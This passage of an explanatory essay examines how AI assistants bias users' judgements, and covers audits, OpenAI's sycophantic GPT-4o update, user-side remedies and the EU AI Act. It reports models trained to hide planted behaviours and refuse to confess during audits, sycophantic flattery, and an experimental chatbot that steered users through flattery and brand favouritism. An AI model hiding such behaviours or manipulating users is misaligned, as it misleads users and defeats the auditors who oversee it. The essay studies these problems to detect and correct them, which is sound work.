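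Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models by planting each of 14 behaviours in four different ways. One behaviour was agreeing with users who were wrong, and another was subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The audit succeeded if any guess was right.

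With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of its attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58%. With this tool, a second model wrote many different openings in plain text, and the model being tested continued them instead of answering a user. Tools that read the model's internal calculations helped with some models but did worse overall.

The agent's success depended heavily on how researchers had trained the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of audits of the hardest. For the hardest type, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company that tested its auditing methods only on easy models would have too much confidence in those methods.

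Two of the planted behaviours show what short tests can miss. Using ordinary chat, the agent succeeded in 17 of 64 attempts to identify models that deferred to users. It succeeded in 41 of 64 when it could also read long conversations conducted by an automated tester. Anthropic's political test grades one answer to each prompt, so it might well miss a model that gives way only after a user insists several times.

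The other behaviour was praising everything Anthropic researchers showed the model, while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely tried claiming to work at Anthropic. It succeeded when a tool made the model write the user's half of a conversation, because the model often invented users who worked there. A fixed list of questions is unlikely to include every identity a tester would need to claim to reveal a hidden loyalty.

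These success rates may be too optimistic for real products. Ten guesses are generous, and training on a single behaviour may leave clearer traces than a bias that arises gradually from ordinary training. But the agent was a fairly small model with a limited budget, and better auditors might find more. An audit can also correctly report that a model has no hidden aim while its summaries still favour the first article it was given.

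Outsiders can examine the internal calculations of models that anyone can download, but for most leading products only the developer can do this. The most successful tools worked without this access, but they required control over the exact text the model receives, which an ordinary chat app doesn't offer.

### When behaviour can't reveal a bias

Companies also have vast records of what their users click, accept and choose. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that these records alone cannot be used to detect one simple kind of bias in users' reasoning.

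Suppose Ruth chooses between two news sites each morning, and a company sees only which one she opens. Site A has a useful report on 60% of days and site B on 20%. Ruth recognises 75% of the useful reports as useful, but she also mistakes 15% of the useless ones for useful. For each site,

share that seems useful = 0.75 × share that is useful + 0.15 × share that is not

Site A therefore seems useful to her on 51% of days and site B on 27%. Suppose her sister judges every report correctly but has different interests, so that the sites really are useful to the sister on 51% and 27% of days.

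If the sisters start with the same expectations and choose in the same way, they are equally likely to open site A on the first day. Whichever site they open, it is as likely to seem useful to one sister as to the other, so their expectations change in the same way. The same is true on every later day. Their clicks therefore follow exactly the same probabilities, and no method can identify the biased sister from any number of clicks. In simulations of this kind, statistical classifiers were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

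The bias can even reverse someone's preference. If Ruth recognised only 30% of useful reports and mistook 80% of useless ones for useful, site A would seem useful on 50% of days and site B on 70%. She would come to prefer site B, the worse site, and her clicks would look like those of a sensible reader for whom site B really was more useful.

The proof assumes that the observer doesn't know how good the reports were. In the simulations, an observer who did know could tell the two kinds of user apart. Records of what people clicked are therefore much more informative if someone has independently checked what they were reading.

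An observer can also expose some biases by manipulating the outcomes people experience. Biechy and colleagues consider confirmation bias, in which a user who is confident about an option tends to see its failures as successes. If the observer makes that option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user soon abandons it, while a biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations where the observer also dictated the user's choices during the test, 16 consecutive failures were enough to tell biased from unbiased users correctly 95% of the time. When simulated users chose freely, the test took 27 rounds, and an unbiased user experienced about ten failures before giving up on the option.

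The same intervention can miss the simpler, fixed kind of bias. If Ruth always recognised a useless report, and her only fault was overlooking some useful ones, a run of useless reports would look the same to both sisters. If she sometimes mistook useless reports for useful ones, the run would reveal something about her bias, but the researchers did not work out how much. It is also unknown whether clicks alone could reveal confirmation bias.

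These results come from mathematics and simulations, and nobody has tried the method on people. Sixteen failures in a row would drive most users away, and Biechy and colleagues say that nobody should fabricate outcomes for real users. They suggest showing volunteers genuine, checkable evidence against their beliefs when little is at stake. For example, researchers could show Ruth several of her favourite site's published corrections and see whether she visits the site less often. They would also need to know how reliable the site is overall, because sticking with a good source after a few mistakes is not a bias.

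### The update that passed its tests

OpenAI ran into a related problem in April 2025, when it took users' approval as a sign that an update to GPT-4o was good for them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made ChatGPT flatter people, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions.

Several changes had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model during training for replies like those users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

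Before release, the company put the update through four kinds of check:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of skills and behaviour | Generally good, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |

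Sycophancy had come up in earlier discussions at OpenAI, but the testers did not explicitly flag it, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Managers had to weigh favourable numbers against the testers' vague unease, and they released the update because users in the trial had liked it. The software developer Willison (2025) thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

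The user trial compared versions of the model by testing them on real users, which outside researchers can seldom do. It failed because it measured approval. People preferred sycophantic replies in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, so such a trial would probably favour a sycophantic model. More participants would only have made the company more confident in the wrong answer. A mirrored political test might also have missed the problem if the model flattered both sides equally.

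A better test would have been to ask the same question with opposite opinions attached and count how often the answer changed to match the opinion. OpenAI was researching related problems but had not made that research part of its release process. It has since said it would add sycophancy tests to that process.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained publicly, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports. By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at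 the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

People caught the problem within days, but it was unusually easy to notice because the flattery was blatant and users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. A slight slant in how ChatGPT summarised evidence would probably have drawn few complaints. The episode is also weak evidence that testers' impressions are reliable in general, because nobody has published how often testers felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be harmless.

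### What researchers outside the companies can see

Outsiders could talk to the new GPT-4o as soon as it was released, but they learned about the trial, the missing tests and the testers' doubts only because OpenAI chose to describe them. Outsiders can question public products, recruit people for experiments and ask volunteers to share their data. Gauthier and colleagues studied X's algorithm without the company's help by asking users to switch a setting that X already offered. Chatbots have no comparable setting that changes only how much they flatter users.

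Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers apply to a national regulator for internal data from some online platforms and search engines. It covers those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. Their project must help people understand systemic risks in the EU, such as harm to elections, or assess what companies do about those risks.

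If the regulator approves a request, it can require the company to provide the data, although the company can ask for changes if the request would threaten security or trade secrets. Researchers who meet similar conditions can also get data that is already public on the platform, such as posts, without this approval.

This could fill a large gap for feeds, because researchers could study what an algorithm showed to thousands of people instead of guessing from simulated accounts or a few volunteers. If the company had kept the records, they might find out whether people in towns like Ruth's saw mostly the highest soot readings last winter. Chatbots are a harder case, because a company that offers one has these duties only if the Commission designates the service. Private conversations are also far more sensitive than a list of posts that appeared in a feed.

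Even full records can't show whether an algorithm changed anyone's beliefs, just as chat transcripts can't. Researchers would have to survey consenting users, link their answers to the records, and compare users randomly assigned different versions of the algorithm. They could ask for the results of experiments a company has already run, but many of those will have measured clicks and time spent rather than beliefs. Article 40 does not require a company to run a new experiment that measures beliefs.

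## Can the distortion be prevented or corrected?

Suppose an audit finds that Ruth's assistant leans against the ban, and the company puts a notice saying so above every answer. Similar warnings failed in the writing-assistant experiments, perhaps partly because people can believe a warning without being able to use it. To use this one, Ruth would need to know how far the assistant has moved her and which of her reasons came from it, but the notice doesn't include that information.

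Suppose an AI assistant shifts the opinions of half its users by one point on a five-point scale and doesn't affect the rest. If everyone hears about the average effect and moves back by half a point, the group's average is right again, but each person is now half a point away from what she would otherwise have thought. The average error per person is still half a point, as it was before the correction. A useful remedy therefore has to prevent the influence or help each person find where it affected her reasoning.

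### Judging before the AI does

The easiest remedy is for people to write down what they think before they open the assistant, even if they write only that they don't know. People rarely admit this once they have seen an AI's answer. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants suspended judgement about 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% with it. Paying them for accuracy raised the rate with advice only to 7%, although it made them more willing to override the advice.

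Starting a task without AI seems to improve people's reasoning only when they have enough time. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to read a set of conflicting documents and write an essay defending a decision on a civic question. Some had a chatbot from the start. Others began without one and either got it for the last third of the time or never got it. With 30 minutes, those who began without the chatbot wrote better essays and remembered the documents better. With 10 minutes, those who had it from the start wrote better essays. People's ratings of their own critical thinking hardly differed, so they would probably not have noticed which approach worked better for them.

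Writing down an answer before seeing AI advice leaves people with a record of what they first thought, but it doesn't make them immune to the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), participants made predictions, saw advice from one, three or five simple AI models that were each right 70% of the time, and then answered again. When three models unanimously contradicted a correct first answer, people stuck to it in only 21% of cases for a stranger's income, 32% for whether someone wanted a second date and 42% for whether a defendant would reoffend. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports that pathology practitioners gave an AI system's estimate nearly as much weight as their own independent one, and gave it more weight under time pressure. Doing so could be sensible if the system is as accurate as they are, but they would give a biased system the same weight.

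### Asking for the other side

Ruth could also ask the assistant for the strongest case against its answer. Few studies have tested this habit directly. The nearest evidence comes from the conspiracy experiments, where a second conversation undid the effect of the first by pointing out its false claims. Ruth's assistant, however, may not detect that its answer was misleading. Two cases of equal length can also make lopsided evidence look balanced, so she should ask roughly how much evidence each side has.

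An assistant could offer opposing arguments without being asked. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes one that chooses between arguments for and against its own answer according to how much the user trusts it. This would help people who never think to ask, but it gives the assistant another choice about what they hear.

### Consulting several systems

A second AI system is useful to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even from different companies. People who use only the most accurate models therefore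 get less variety than they might expect from the number of companies.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and they agree on an answer. How much Ruth should trust it depends on how their mistakes are related:

| Relation between the models' mistakes | Likelihood ratio of agreement | Chance the shared answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 12 | 2% |
| Same wrong answer 60% of the time when both are wrong | 6.7 | 4% |
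| The same, and the second model fails on half of the questions the first gets wrong | 2.9 | 8% |

The 60% was measured, and the other figures are assumptions. Agreement is still some evidence in the last row, but a shared error is four times as likely as Ruth would expect from independent advisers.

Models can also share a bias. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known. All three overestimated how often the answer would be "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Spiro also reports a correlation of 0.77 between their errors, but this overstates the similarity because each error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found a few hard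 science questions that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models all got wrong, often with high confidence, though the sample was too small to establish much.

Biases that AI models share are hard to detect on matters of opinion, because there are no correct answers to check against. The three writing assistants that Röttger and colleagues tested all made people's opinions seem stronger, and Cheng and colleagues found that AI models generally endorsed users more than human advisers did. Someone who asks a second chatbot about a quarrel may therefore find that it also takes their side.

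Tsuchiya and Baba found a modest benefit from using three AI advisers instead of one. Accuracy rose from about 71% to 74% on incomes and from 64% to 68% on dating, but did not change significantly on reoffending. Five advisers did no better than one on any task. The researchers picked models that were equally accurate but disagreed on individual cases, so popular chatbots might help less. Ruth would probably gain more from a different kind of source, such as the council's measurements or a doctor. In Spiro's data, a human forecasting community's combined forecasts were far more accurate than those of any of the three models, all now old.

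### Reading the sources first

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues, Amazon's AI summaries lost more than half their influence when people read the customer reviews first. The results suggest that reading the reviews after the summary also helps. When the two conflicted, people changed their product rating 77% of the time if they read the reviews second, but only 54% of the time if they read the summary second. The researchers conclude that reviews can displace an impression left by a summary, but that summaries do little to change an impression formed from reviews.

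This remedy takes up the time the summary was supposed to save. Participants had four reviews to read, while a real product may have thousands. Wang and colleagues also cite research finding that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on any links below it, so many never reach the text that might correct the distortion.

If Ruth has time for only one follow-up request, she should ask for sources rather than an explanation. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. But Ruth can't use sources to find out what is missing if the assistant that left out fourteen findings also chooses the links.

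### Prompts that force people to think

All these habits require self-discipline, so some researchers have tried building them into the software. Medicine and aviation have long used checklists and compulsory pauses to interrupt snap judgements. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos adapted the idea for AI advice under the name "cognitive forcing". Their software made people either commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, wait for the advice, or ask for it. This reduced uncritical acceptance more than explaining the advice did. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) points out that people often found the most effective prompts frustrating or cumbersome.

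Later results are mixed. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) reports one of the more encouraging ones. University students drafted a research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four of which the researchers had designed to be flawed. The flaws included an irrelevant data source and invented references. The main comparison involved 129 students, some of whom had to write a reason for accepting or rejecting each suggestion.

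| | Accepted sound suggestions | Accepted flawed suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| No reason required | 81% | 65% |
| Written reason required | 86% | 41% |

Half the suggestions were sound and half were flawed, and the share of correct decisions rose from 58% to about 73%, so the students had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. They still accepted two in five of the flawed suggestions, and many of their written reasons were superficial. Some mistakes came from not knowing enough about data analysis, which reflection would not fix.

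*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar requirement during live conversations and found no clear benefit. In the study, 150 people used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The chatbot tried to steer them at ten points, through flattery, favouritism towards a brand and other tactics. In two of the five groups, when a separate AI model detected one of these tactics, a cartoon dog beside the chat barked, named the tactic and asked a question about it.

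| Help provided | Followed the chatbot's steering |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the tactics beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing plus a writing exercise | 59.3% |
| Live warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Live warning that required a written reply | 63.0% |

Of the four kinds of help, only the dismissable warning differed significantly from no help. When the chatbot promoted a hotel that was more expensive and had worse ratings than the alternative, 50% of the group without help chose it, compared with 13% of the group with the dismissable warning. Each group had only 30 people, so the ranking of the four kinds of help could easily change in a larger study.

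The dog's warning may have worked where the warnings about biased writing assistants failed because it pointed to a particular message just before people had to make a choice. But turning down a hotel is also easier than working out which of your own opinions to revise. The warning doesn't seem to have made people better at spotting manipulation themselves. Participants could flag suspicious messages, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

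### When distrust costs more than it saves

A remedy that makes people reject more bad advice can still leave them worse off if they also reject good advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) provides a simple way to check. In its experiment the AI was right 75% of the time, so

accuracy = 0.75 × share of right advice followed + 0.25 × share of wrong advice rejected

Suppose advice is right 75% of the time, and people follow 90% of the right advice and reject 30% of the wrong advice. They are then correct 75% of the time. If a warning makes them 10 percentage points less likely to follow any advice, they follow 80% of the right advice and reject 40% of the wrong advice, and their accuracy falls to 70%. Because right advice is three times as common as wrong advice, they would have to reject three more percentage points of the wrong advice for every point of right advice they stopped following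 to keep their accuracy at 75%.

The experiment tested several ways of splitting the AI's advice into parts that could disagree with one another. These changed how often people followed the advice, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. Tao's students did improve at this. We can't tell whether people improved with the barking dog, because the table covers only the moments when the chatbot was steering them, so someone who ignored everything it recommended would have had a perfect score.

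### Showing people what moved them

Wang and colleagues suggest telling people afterwards which source influenced them most, because their participants already distrusted AI summaries and were influenced anyway. Nobody has tested this yet. An assistant could ask Ruth to rate her support for the ban before and after a conversation, then show her how much her own rating had changed, rather than a group average. She could not tell from this whether she had been misled or had learned something. Seeing the change might also make her stick to her first answer to avoid looking gullible.

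Other tools try to mark the influence in the text itself. Vigil is a browser extension for social media and news sites, which Kang, Noels and De Bie (2026) built to detect wording that exploits common biases. If Ruth used it on her feed, it would work like this:

1. A panel opens beside the page and keeps track of which post she is looking at.
2. When she clicks "Analyze", the software checks the post for 14 kinds of trigger, such as loaded language, appeals to authority and repetition. It uses either a list of typical phrases or a language model.
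3. It underlines the suspect words, names the bias they might exploit and explains why.
4. She can then ask for a more neutral version, look at alternatives or hide the post. One click brings back the original.

The simpler versions run entirely in the browser, so nobody else sees what the user reads. Analysing a post with a language model typically takes three to four seconds.

Kang and colleagues found no suitable test for bias triggers, so they used 75 news articles in which people had marked propaganda techniques. When Vigil reported a technique in an article, it was right 62.6% of the time (its precision, P). Its overall score, F, was 0.533. F combines precision with recall, R, the share of the techniques present that it found:

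F = 2PR / (P + R), which gives R = 46%

Vigil missed more than half of the techniques, and over a third of its detections were wrong. The researchers favoured precision because they think false alarms damage trust more than misses do. They have not yet tested whether Vigil helps readers judge anything better. It also looks only at wording, so it would underline nothing in Ruth's stream of true, plainly written reports of high soot readings.

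### Who checks the checker?

One objection is that these tools are themselves AI systems that choose what the user notices. In automatic mode, Vigil covers each new post until it has rewritten or hidden it, so the user never sees the original first. If it changed "hurt working families" to "raise heating costs", it would remove some emotive language, but also the writer's point about who would pay. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no established test of whether such rewrites are good.

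A checker can itself be wrong. The watchdog raised about 13 alerts per person in the group with dismissable warnings, and about four of them came at points where the researchers had not planned any manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also cite evidence that a faulty monitor can steer people away from accurate information, and that people stop noticing warnings they see too often. A checker may also share the blind spots of the system it checks. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistake.

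Defenders can reply that a biased checker can still be useful, as long as its mistakes differ from the chatbot's and the user can see what it is doing. Vigil's code is public, and the watchdog uses a model that anyone can download, so neither depends on the company whose product it monitors. This is a good defence of tools that flag a passage and leave it in place, because Ruth can read the passage and disagree, but it doesn't support automatic rewriting well, because she would have to trust the tool's hidden choices in place of the chatbot's.

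### What developers can change

Developers can remove some distortions at the source, so users don't have to correct for them. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that the share of sycophantic replies to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. This is the company's own measurement, and a model that flatters users less may still confirm what they already believe. When Batista and Griffiths ran their number game on the later GPT-5.1, its default behaviour still left people more confident and mostly wrong.

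Making a chatbot less agreeable can make it less popular, as Naveed and Fain found with their accuracy-first version. A company that makes this change alone may lose users to a more flattering competitor. The drop in popularity might be smaller if developers kept the friendly tone and changed only how readily the model gives in.

Publishing a chatbot's standing instructions is easier, and Anthropic already does this for its Claude apps. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and started publishing them. Publication makes it riskier to add a few lines telling an assistant to favour one side, as researchers did in the writing experiments. But it doesn't reveal any bias the model acquired in training, and outsiders have to trust that the published instructions are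 the ones in use.

The book-shopping experiment suggests that keeping advertisers from influencing the chatbot's wording matters more than labelling advertisements. People chose sponsored books far more often when the chatbot argued for them than when it only listed them first, and labels and a warning removed little of that difference. Separating advertisements from answers would therefore prevent most of the effect, but companies would lose the extra sales that make persuasive placement attractive.

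### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The European Union has banned some manipulative AI outright. Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act has applied since February 2025, and breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. To show a breach, an authority has to establish four things:

- The system used subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
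- The aim or the effect was to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- This led them to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

An effect is enough to meet the second condition, so a company can't escape the ban by saying it meant no harm. The word "purposefully" in the first condition makes it less clear whether the ban covers accidental bias. In its non-binding guidelines of February 2025, the European Commission accepts that a system may pick up manipulative techniques in training without anyone intending it. The Commission also leaves lawful persuasion outside the ban.

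The third condition is hard to prove for an individual. In the book experiment, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book with the search engine and 61.2% did so with the openly persuasive chatbot. At least 63% of the people who chose a sponsored book with that chatbot (38.8 of every 61.2) would therefore have chosen an unsponsored one with the search engine, so it is more likely than not that the chatbot changed any one buyer's choice. When the chatbot hid its intent, 40.7% chose a sponsored book, and the same calculation gives a minimum of only 45%. An individual case against this version would be harder to prove, even though it seems closer to what the law is meant to stop. An authority could rely on the effect on buyers as a group, but it would still have to show significant harm, which an unwanted e-book is unlikely to be.

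Most of the influences on Ruth would fall outside the ban for similar reasons. An autocomplete tool that shifts her opinion by a fraction of a point may never change a decision, and a summary that accidentally omits half the evidence may involve no manipulative technique. The ban fits extreme cases better, such as a chatbot that manipulates someone in a crisis into giving up medical treatment. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the ban by early October 2026, so it is unclear how much evidence of influence a regulator or court would demand.
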